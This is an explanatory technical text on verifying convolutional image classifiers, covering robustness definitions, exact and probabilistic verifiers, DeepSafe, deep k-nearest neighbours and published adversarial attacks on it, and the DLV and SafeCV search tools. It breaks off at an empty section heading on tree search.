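# Probabilistic verification of convolutional networks from examples and search around their inputs

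## What it means to verify a convolutional network's decision

A convolutional neural network applies the same small filters across an image. It is used mainly in vision, for tasks from reading handwritten digits to recognising road signs. Such a network may classify an image correctly but misclassify an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Verifying a decision means showing that no such failure exists within a stated distance of the image or, in a weaker sense, that failures there are rare. Proving that none exists takes a lot of computation, so some methods use less by examining examples around the image and inferring from them how likely failure is, or how far away the nearest failure lies.

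### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products to get one entry of the output. A 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 5-by-5 image has nine positions, so the output is a 3-by-3 grid. Because the layer uses the same nine weights at every position, it responds to an edge anywhere in the image and needs far fewer weights than a layer with a separate weight for every pixel.

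A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A pooling layer then shrinks the grid, commonly by keeping the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, so a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. Most networks repeat these steps several times. The last layers are fully connected, so each output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The final one gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

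An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 94.98%. They took one image of a 6 and perturbed the features that the convolutional and pooling layers had extracted from it, rather than its pixels. When each feature could move by at most 0.2, no combination of changes altered the label. With a limit of 0.3, some combination changed the label to 5, and with a limit of 0.5, another changed it to 8. They converted one of the misclassified feature sets back into an image, which was noisy but still recognisable to a person.

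### Distance, robustness and margin

Whether two images are "close" depends on how we measure the distance between them. For example, if a four-pixel image x = (0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3) is altered to x′ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3), one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4.

| Distance | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute differences | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
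| L2 | square root of the sum of squared differences | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single difference | 0.4 |

The choice of distance determines which changes to an image are allowed. An L0 distance of 1 allows a single pixel to go from black to white, while an L∞ distance of 8/255 allows every pixel to change, but by at most eight of the usual 256 brightness levels. None of the four distances measures how different two pictures look. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks unchanged but can be far from the original on all four.

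Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to x, and ‖x′ − x‖ for the chosen distance. The neighbourhood of x with radius r is the set of inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The network has local robustness at x, for that radius, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Nothing here requires the label to be correct, so a network can be robustly wrong.

The margin turns this yes-or-no property into a number. If c is the label at x, the margin at x′ is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The label stays c as long as the margin is positive, so a network can be verified by finding the lowest margin in the neighbourhood and checking its sign. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) states verification as this minimisation problem. The robustness radius is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. An adversarial example at distance d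 shows that the radius is at most d, and a proof of local robustness for radius r shows that it is at least r. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) divides much of the field into formal verification, which gives lower bounds, and adversarial testing, which gives upper bounds.

### Exact and incomplete verifiers

Verifiers work on whole sets of inputs at once because a neighbourhood can contain too many images to check one at a time. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image may stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, the neighbourhood can contain as many as 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

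An exact verifier, which most papers call "complete", proves the property for every input in a region or returns a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster and computes a lower bound on the smallest margin in the region. If that bound is positive, the property is proved. If it is negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the case remains undecided.

A toy network shows why an incomplete method can fail to decide a claim. The network has one input z between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals the absolute value of z. The claim to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks as the incomplete method needing the least computation, carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Each of the two units lies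 between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2 and cannot confirm the claim, even though it is true. The bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that the two units are never positive together. Splitting the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 resolves this, because in each half one of the units is zero and the sum is at most 1.

Many exact verifiers automate this splitting, which is called branch and bound, but the number of splits can be a problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that a naive encoding of a network with n ReLU units leads in the worst case to 2^n subproblems, one for each way of setting every unit to active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero). Their algorithm delays splits as long as it can, because many units never need one.

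The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions while the output satisfies others, for instance whether a counterexample exists. It is in NP because, once the active units have been guessed, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses has a satisfying assignment. For inputs of 0 or 1, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes a logical "or", since it equals 1 if any input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard even with a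 single hidden layer and a single output. The hardness disappears if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound.

A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would therefore prove that P = NP, which remains an open question. NP-completeness does not establish that verification needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, did imply exponential time for 3-SAT, but algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the algorithms' running time on n variables as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), slightly below exponential, and argue that an older and weaker hypothesis is still plausible. These results do not yet make verifiers faster, because algorithms of this design bring no benefit on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, according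 to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

In practice, exact verifiers solve many problems but run out of time on many others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for six convolutional networks trained with the aim of making proofs easier. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. The worst result was for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with an L∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 85.37% of the images correctly. The tool proved robustness for 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided.

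### Failure probability in place of proof

The probabilistic approach uses a distribution over the neighbourhood of x, such as the uniform one, and defines the failure probability p as the chance that an input x′ drawn from it has f(x′) ≠ f(x). The task is to show that p ≤ η, where η is the allowed failure probability. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that this is usually what matters for systems in benign surroundings, since safety engineering works with acceptable failure rates and seldom demands zero. The argument is reasonable for those systems, but an attacker could still find adversarial examples when p is small. The guarantee is also only as relevant as the chosen distribution. For example, independent noise on every pixel is easy to sample but does not much resemble rain on a lens.

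Guarantees of this type involve three different statements, and readers often confuse them.

A probability over perturbations applies to only one image. Even if at most one in a thousand noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign gets a different label, the rate for another photograph is still unknown.

For a probability over the data distribution, the photograph is drawn at random too, from those the camera would deliver. It is then perturbed, and the test records whether the label changes. Zhao defines one such quantity as the average of the single-image probabilities across the data. This average does not show how failures are spread across photographs. A failure rate of 1% may mean that every photograph fails under 1% of perturbations, or that one photograph in a hundred fails under all of them.

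Confidence is a property of the statistical procedure. The error chance δ is the probability, over the random sample, that the resulting guarantee is false. With δ = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred produces a false bound on average. An engineer who certifies 1,000 photographs separately at that level would get at most ten false certificates on average.

The terminology does not help. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced "probabilistic robustness" as a property over the data distribution, whereas Zhao applies the term to perturbations of a single input as well. Mangal and colleagues draw two inputs x and x′ from the data distribution D and consider only pairs within distance r. Writing s(x) for the vector of class scores, they require

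Pr( ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − η.

The number k is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the scores can change per unit of change in the input. They argue that local robustness is too strict where nobody is attacking, because it counts a failure on an absurdly unlikely input, and too narrow, because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to check. Requiring local robustness at every input would not work, because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and nearby inputs on opposite sides of it break the rule. The weak point of their definition is its condition on distance. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small r of each other, so the pairs the definition covers are very hard to sample. Their 2019 paper proposed an algorithm but contained no experiments.

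### The plain sampling bound and the rank argument

For a single image the simplest procedure needs nothing but random draws. Fix n in advance, draw n independent inputs from the stated distribution, and run the network on each. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. Whenever p is larger than 1 − δ^(1/n), that chance is smaller than δ. So after n clean draws one may state, with error chance at most δ, that

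p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

With 10,000 clean draws and δ = 0.01, ln(100) is about 4.605 and the bound on p is about 0.00046. The number of pixels and the number of layers don't appear in the formula and affect only the time it takes to run the network once. Going from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.0001 only doubles the number of draws needed for the same bound. But the number of draws grows in inverse proportion to the bound, so at δ = 0.01 a bound of one in a million takes about 4.6 million clean draws, and one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion.

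This formula applies only when none of the draws fails. Several of the methods in Zhao's survey use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures and bounds p by the observed failure rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the same 10,000 draws with no failures, however, it gives a bound of about 0.015, some 33 times as large.

Conformal prediction, covered at length in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), bases its guarantee on ranks. Each of n calibration examples and one new example gets a score that is large when the model is badly wrong. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then, ties aside, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. So with probability at least 1 − η, the new score does not exceed the ⌈(1 − η)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, which is the 990th smallest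 when n = 999 and η = 0.01. This probability is an average over both the calibration set and the new example, and *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) warns that it does not hold for each particular test case.

### Reasoning from instances

Instance-based reasoning draws a conclusion about a new input from stored or sampled inputs near it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example, keep their training examples and label a new input by a vote among the closest ones. The use of this reasoning in verification has no distinct school or standard name. Researchers have published the relevant methods as data-driven, statistical, quantitative or probabilistic verification, so a literature search needs all four terms.

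A nearest-neighbour vote assumes that inputs close together share a label, and adversarial examples are the cases where a network violates this assumption. A verification method therefore needs another basis for drawing conclusions about inputs it has not examined. Random sampling provides one, but it gives guarantees only about proportions of inputs. A valid Lipschitz constant provides another. If the margin at x is m and cannot change by more than k per unit of distance, the label stays the same everywhere within distance m/k of x.

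## Checking decisions against stored examples with DeepSafe and deep k-nearest neighbours

Stored examples can help with verification in two ways. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, used them only to choose which regions of the input space an exact verifier would check. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked up the stored examples closest to a new image at every layer of a network and treated their labels as evidence for or against the prediction, without using a verifier.

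### How DeepSafe chooses and checks a region

Each neighbourhood a verifier checks must first be given a centre and a radius. The centre is usually a test image and the radius a small fixed value, so the guarantee covers only that image and its near copies. DeepSafe takes both the centre and the radius from the labelled data to try to cover larger regions.

DeepSafe starts from k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. K-means picks random centres, assigns each point to the closest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. Because k-means ignores labels, a cluster can mix several classes. Gopinath and colleagues therefore made the clustering label-guided. They start with as many clusters as there are labels, then run k-means again inside any cluster that holds more than one label,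 with one new cluster for each label present, until every cluster holds a single label. The clustering doesn't use the network's weights, so the same clusters would work for any network trained on the same task.

Each cluster has a centre x₀, the mean of its members. DeepSafe uses the members' average distance from x₀ as the radius r of the ball that the verifier checks. Using the largest distance would include the whole cluster, but the edge of that ball may lie where data are sparse and labels uncertain. The smaller ball is a safer guess, but it leaves out some members unless all are equally far from x₀.

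DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n points, and checks the densest first. Because this density is a count per unit of distance rather than volume, it compares clusters only roughly and doesn't estimate how probable the inputs are.

For a cluster with label a, the solver receives one query for each wrong label b. It looks for an input x′ that satisfies both

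‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ r and s_b(x′) ≥ s_a(x′),

where s_a and s_b are the network's scores for the two labels. If no such input exists, the network never chooses b anywhere in the ball. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. For a network that reads traffic lights, one might insist on a proof that it never takes a green light for red but tolerate an occasional green taken for yellow. A proof for every wrong label gives ordinary local robustness throughout the ball. When the solver does find an input, b scores at least as high as a there, but some third label may score higher than both, so the counterexample need not carry the label that the query named.

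The queries run in order of the wrong labels' scores at the centre, highest first. The runner-up is the label most likely to outscore *a* somewhere in the ball, and solvers of this kind usually find a counterexample faster than they prove that none exists. Small balls also make each query easier, because many ReLU units are always active or always inactive over a narrow range of inputs. The solver can replace each of these units with a linear equation instead of splitting on it.

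Gopinath and colleagues used the solver Reluplex, which accepts linear and piecewise-linear conditions and so can handle L1 distance but not L2. Where they had clustered by L2 distance, they kept the radius r and ran the query with L1. In their 2017 text, they justify this by stating that the L1 distance never exceeds the L2 distance, which is backwards. For the four-pixel image in the previous section, L1 was 0.7 and L2 was 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, because an L1 ball fits inside the L2 ball of the same radius, so any counterexample found in it belongs to the cluster's region. However, a proof covers only the L1 ball, which in five dimensions has about 5% of the L2 ball's volume.

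### Do inputs near a cluster's centre share a label?

DeepSafe assumes that every input within distance r of x₀ has the same true label as the cluster, so it treats any other label that the network gives inside the ball as an error. If the assumption is false, the solver may return a "counterexample" that the network classified correctly, or prove robustness in a region where the true label changes.

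*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) has the best available measurements of how close two differently labelled images come in L∞ distance. The measurements come from exact nearest-neighbour search on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual radius in attack experiments |
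|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

In every row the distance between classes is more than twice the usual radius, so the neighbourhoods of two differently labelled images do not overlap. The figure for SVHN leaves out three exceptions among 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. In Restricted ImageNet, the exceptions are three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Identical pictures with different labels would also stop label-guided clustering from finishing, because k-means cannot separate them.

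Later work sometimes overstates the gap. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines r as half the distance between classes and puts it at three to seven times the usual radius, but the ratio Yang and colleagues give is for the full distance. Half the distance is about 3.7 times the usual radius on MNIST and 1.5 times on SVHN.

These results support DeepSafe's hypothesis only for small neighbourhoods of real images. DeepSafe centres each ball on an average of images, which may not look like any of them, and on MNIST it uses L1 distance. Two images that differ by 0.5 in each of 100 pixels are 0.5 apart in L∞ but 50 apart in L1. An L1 ball of radius 50 would also allow 50 pixels to go from black to white, enough to add a stroke to a digit. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the radii of their MNIST clusters, so it is hard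 to judge how far to trust the hypothesis there. Yang and colleagues also caution that they measured finite samples, so closer pairs may exist in the underlying distribution but be too rare to appear in a test set.

Yang and colleagues proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Their proof uses a classifier that measures the distance from x to each class and picks the closest. An input from class a is at distance zero from a and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by at most r leaves it within r of a and at least r from the others, so no other class comes closer than a. This classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, which nobody does, and the proof doesn't constrain what a trained network does. But because such a classifier exists, a network's failure well inside the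 gap between classes is due to the network and its training, not to overlap between the classes.

### DeepSafe's results

Gopinath and colleagues ran their first experiment on a controller from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network's five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its output is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Gopinath and colleagues report eight hidden layers of 300 ReLU units each, but Katz and colleagues, who verified the same family of networks with Reluplex, report a total of 300 units per network.

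The clustering grouped 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with only one. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest clusters and allowed 12 hours for each.

| Outcome for a cluster | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved safe for every wrong label | 18 |
| Proved safe for some wrong labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

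The outcomes add up to 36 of the 40 clusters, and the paper does not account for the other four. The 18 proofs out of 40 do not give a success rate for the whole network, because the 40 clusters are the densest of more than seven thousand and the proofs cover only the inner L1 balls.

Gopinath and colleagues checked the six clusters with counterexamples further, because the network's developers advised that a counterexample was more likely to be a genuine error if it shared one of the angles and both speeds with correctly classified inputs nearby. They fixed those three inputs, first at the values of the cluster's centre and then at the combination most common in the cluster, and ran the queries again. The counterexamples disappeared in two clusters. Some remained in the other four, and the developers accepted these as real errors but considered them borderline cases of little practical importance.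 This check relied on domain knowledge and would be harder to repeat for photographs, where no short list of inputs has such a clear meaning.

DeepSafe did much worse on MNIST. The 60,000 training images split into 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with only one. The larger clusters held about 13 images on average, compared with 375 inputs on ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters against nine wrong labels each, and the solver found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 combinations. The two exceptions were the lowest-scoring labels at the centres of the two densest clusters. The team converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. The images included 1s that the network classified as an 8, a 4 and a 3.

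Exact verifiers have become much faster since 2017, so the timeouts on ACAS Xu are partly due to the slower solvers available then. A faster solver would not have changed the failures on MNIST, because the counterexamples would still be valid. A more robust network or smaller balls might have made proofs possible.

These tests do not show how DeepSafe performs on convolutional networks. The ACAS Xu controller is fully connected, and Gopinath and colleagues do not give the architecture of their MNIST network. The abstract of the conference version (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) names the same two test cases and mentions no convolutional network.

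In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu later adapt this approach by dropping the fixed radius. They start from the cluster's centre and use a solver to find how far the network's label provably stays the same around it. This can give a smaller valid region where DeepSafe would return only a counterexample. They suggest storing the verified regions and using them as guards at runtime, so that a safety controller can tell whether a new input falls inside one. The guards are useful only if new inputs often fall inside these regions, and the many single-image clusters on MNIST suggest that this may be uncommon for images.

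### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Gopinath and colleagues thought that irrelevant detail in the inputs might cause the frequent splitting, and proposed clustering on a smaller set of more abstract features. A network's layers provide such features. Papernot and McDaniel's method, deep k-nearest neighbours, uses them to compare images, but it produces no regions or proofs.

Papernot and McDaniel leave the trained network unchanged. They run every training image through it and store each layer's output. They also set aside a few hundred labelled images for calibration. A new image x then goes through five steps.

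1. Run x through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose stored outputs are most similar to that of x. A hashing scheme narrows the search, so that x need not be compared with every stored image.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count, α(x, j), is the nonconformity of x with label j.
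4. Compute q_j(x), the fraction of calibration images whose own count, taken with their true label, is at least α(x, j).
5. Predict the label with the largest q_j(x). That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

The network for MNIST had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so each image had 300 neighbours. Suppose that 290 are 6s and 10 are 5s. The nonconformity is then 10 for the label 6 and 290 for the label 5. If 300 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, and none reaches 290, then q is 0.4 for the label 6 and 0 for the label 5. The method predicts a 6 with a credibility of 0.4.

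A low credibility means that the stored examples give unusually weak support to every label. If x comes from the same source as the calibration images, the rank argument behind conformal prediction shows that the chance of its credibility being 0.05 or less is at most about 5%. A user who rejects everything below that threshold therefore loses few images from that source. The argument does not cover images chosen to fool the system.

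Papernot and McDaniel's main experiments used three convolutional networks, one each for MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. On unaltered images, adding the neighbour search changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. It also gave lower scores than the networks did to images that did not belong to the task. When the MNIST network received letters instead of digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's own top probability averaged 33%. When the SVHN network received photographs from CIFAR-10, the figures were 15% and 52%. High credibility also helped to find errors in the test sets, such as an image of a 4 labelled as a 9.

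Papernot and McDaniel generated adversarial examples with three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does the same in many smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change to the image that is small in L2 distance and causes a misclassification. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the plain network, then that of deep k-nearest neighbours.

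| Dataset | L∞ limit for FGSM and BIM | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 27.1% / 54.9% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 9.3% / 28.6% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 12.3% / 22.3% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

The gain is largest for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Papernot and McDaniel found that few of those images' neighbours carried the wrong label the network had chosen, which is probably why the vote so often recovered the right label. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility. But all three attacks were designed to fool the plain network, without taking the neighbours into account.

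### Attacks that take the neighbours into account

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. For each image, they chose as a "guide" the image from another class with the most similar first-layer output, then altered the original image until its first-layer output came close to the guide's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with an L∞ limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a limit of 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or now showed the other digit, so the method had not exactly made a mistake. Even so, a 70% attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

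Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that an attacker only needs to bring enough neighbours from the wrong class within range, whereas the guide attack tries to reproduce another image's representation. However, the attacker cannot tell from the vote which small changes help, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the same 75 neighbours in place and the result stays the same until it suddenly flips.

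They replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. Write h_λ(x) for the output of layer λ, and t_λ for a typical distance from an image to its 75th neighbour at that layer. The attack selects a set of stored images x_i from the wrong class and looks for an altered image x′ that makes the sum

Σ_i Σ_λ σ( ‖h_λ(x_i) − h_λ(x′)‖ − t_λ )

as small as possible while staying within the allowed distance of x. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so each term is near 0 when x_i is close enough to vote and near 1 when it is too far away. The sum now has a gradient, and ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

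Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST system with the original settings, and it reached 98.83% accuracy on unaltered images. With an L∞ limit of 0.2, the guide attack reduced accuracy only to 88.91%, while their own attack reduced it to 17.44%. With L2 changes averaging 2.16, accuracy fell to zero. They acknowledged that a person might also read a few of their altered digits differently, such as a 4 whose top had closed to resemble a 9.

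Credibility did not solve the problem either. It averaged 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.10 on those from the L∞ attack, but a threshold high enough to reject an image with a credibility of 0.10 could also reject up to about a tenth of ordinary images. When Sitawarin and Wagner gave the attack a larger, fixed L2 limit, the average credibility of the images it produced rose to 0.38.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) presented a stronger attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. It updates the set of stored images and the distance threshold as the altered image changes, and starts the search from several nearby images of other classes. They applied it to deep k-nearest neighbours, to a version that uses only the network's second-to-last layer, and to a related defence that combines features from all layers. None was more robust than an ordinary network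 trained on adversarial examples.

### Why support from stored examples is not a guarantee

Stored examples do give a guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels and uses only the closest example. Let d₁ be the distance from x to the closest stored image with the predicted label, and d₂ the distance to the closest one with any other label. Moving x by a distance ρ increases d₁ by at most ρ and reduces d₂ by at most ρ, so the label cannot change if ρ is less than (d₂ − d₁)/2.

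The bound can be too small to be useful, because d₁ can be large even when large distances between classes make d₂ large. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes this as misalignment, where an image lies closer to some image of another class than to those of its own. On MNIST, two images of the same digit can be 1.0 apart in L∞, the largest distance possible, while the closest images of different digits are 0.737 apart.

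With one neighbour, the robustness radius can also be computed exactly. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) compared attacks on a classifier that told 3s from 5s using 1,000 stored images of each. An earlier exact method found an average L2 radius of 2.475 and took about 30 hours. Sitawarin and Wagner's own attack took five minutes and found counterexamples at an average distance of 2.748, about 11% further away than the closest ones. The number of cases an exact method has to consider grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

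Deep k-nearest neighbours lacks even the simple bound, because it measures distance between layer outputs, and a small change in pixels may move an image a long way at a later layer. Dividing (d₂ − d₁)/2 by a valid Lipschitz constant for the layer would restore a bound in pixels for a single neighbour at that layer, but the guarantee would then come from the constant, which Papernot and McDaniel do not compute. Their credibility score applies only to the image x that the system received. An altered image x′ has its own neighbours and credibility, and high support for x places no limit on either.

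In DeepSafe, by contrast, if the solver proves that one label holds throughout a ball, that remains true however the ball was chosen. The quality of the clusters affects only whether the label is right. Gopinath and colleagues accept that unrepresentative training data could lead the cluster and the network to agree on a wrong label.

### Reusing work between similar queries

DeepSafe gives its solver many nearly identical queries. For example, the nine queries about one MNIST ball differ only in which wrong label they test. Gopinath and colleagues noted that several machines could work on the queries in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. An exact verifier can reduce the total by reusing conclusions from one query in another.

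Learned conflicts are one kind of conclusion that carries over. A conflict is a combination of ReLU settings that the verifier has shown to be impossible. In the toy network of the previous section, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are never both positive, so the verifier can skip every branch of its search that assumes they are. If the proof of a conflict used only the network and the input region, the conflict holds for all nine wrong labels and for any smaller region inside the first. It may not hold in a larger or neighbouring region. If the proof relied on the score condition for a particular wrong label, the verifier can't assume the conflict for another label.

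Mini-batch verification instead combines the neighbourhoods of several images into one query. The verifier encloses them in a common region and tries to prove the property for the whole region. If it succeeds, the property holds for every image in the batch. If it finds a counterexample, it has to divide the batch or go back to single images, because the counterexample may lie in the space between the neighbourhoods. The method therefore saves the most time when most images are robust and the network processes them in similar ways. Two pictures of the same digit can differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixels, so a box around both might include pictures of other digits. Joining them at a later layer, where their values may be closer, can give a tighter region.

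Verifiers can also reuse part of a proof by splitting it at an intermediate layer. Pasareanu's *SafeDNN* describes regions defined by which ReLU units are active rather than by distance from a centre. To show that every input in a region A leads to an output with property B, the verifier looks for a pattern of active and inactive units at some layer. A solver then proves separately that A always produces the pattern and that the pattern always leads to B. On ACAS Xu, this sped up verification significantly, and the solver completed a proof that had timed out as a single query. The proof from the pattern to B does not depend on A, so a verifier can reuse it for any other input region that produces the same pattern.

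## Searching image changes as a game with SafeCV and DeepGame

DeepSafe passed each region to a solver that analyzes all the inputs in it at once. Another way to check a region is to try altered copies of an image one at a time, looking for the closest one that the network misclassifies. Each misclassified copy puts an upper limit on the robustness radius, but drawing conclusions about untried copies is much harder.

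### Layer-by-layer search

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) made the search finite by allowing only certain small steps, called manipulations. A manipulation raises or lowers some chosen values by a fixed amount. Their tool, DLV, applies manipulations repeatedly, and a solver checks whether any sequence of them changes the label while staying inside the region.

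A search that takes steps at the input can miss a failure that lies between them. In one demonstration, a small network labelled points as lying above or below a curve. Huang and colleagues searched a region reaching one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11), in steps of one unit. All nine points on this grid had the same label, although the region also contained points with the other label. They then built a region in the first hidden layer that covered the original one, and took finer steps in the values of two of that layer's neurons. One of these steps reached a point with the other label. DLV works through a network in this way, one layer at a time, and reports that the image is safe if it reaches the output without finding a change of label.

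The guarantee covers only changes that the manipulations can reach. Huang and colleagues proved that it extends to the whole region if every manipulation is minimal, which means roughly that checking the start and end of a step is enough to detect any change of label within it. They acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. For pixels with 256 brightness levels, steps of a single level would be small enough, but there are far too many combinations to try.

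DLV also limits which values it changes. On a convolutional network for MNIST, it chose at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first layer, picking those furthest from the layer's average. In a test on 500 MNIST images, a version that tries changes in one fixed order found adversarial examples for 52.3% of the images when it could change 75 values, 79% with 150, and 98% with 450. A "safe" result with 75 values is therefore weak evidence that the image is safe. On VGG16, a network for photographs with 138 million parameters, DLV could change 20,000 of the second layer's 3.2 million values. The network labeled one street sign a "bird house" after 6,346 changes. Another sign kept its label throughout, but the search covered less than 1% of the layer.

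### How SafeCV chooses pixels

In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) kept the fixed steps but applied them only to pixels. Their tool, SafeCV, uses the network's confidence in each class and needs no access to its weights. It narrows the search by concentrating on parts of the picture that a person is likely to notice.

SafeCV finds these parts with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer-vision method that does not use a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and marks spots that are darker or lighter than their surroundings. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which depends on how well the spot persists across levels of blur. SafeCV centres a bell-shaped probability distribution on each keypoint, making it wider for larger keypoints and giving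 more weight to stronger ones. The search therefore picks pixels near strong keypoints more often, but it can pick any pixel.

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a two-player, turn-based game. The first player picks a keypoint. The second picks pixels belonging to it and decides whether to raise or lower their values. The game ends when the label changes to the target label or the image moves beyond the allowed distance. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original image, so closer adversarial examples give a higher reward.

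In theory the second player can help the first, oppose it or choose at random. In the experiments it helps, so the two players act as a single searcher that makes each choice in two stages. Each move sets one pixel to its lowest or highest value. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has roughly 1000^20 positions even for small images such as those in MNIST, so SafeCV samples it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in board-game programs.

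### One round of tree search

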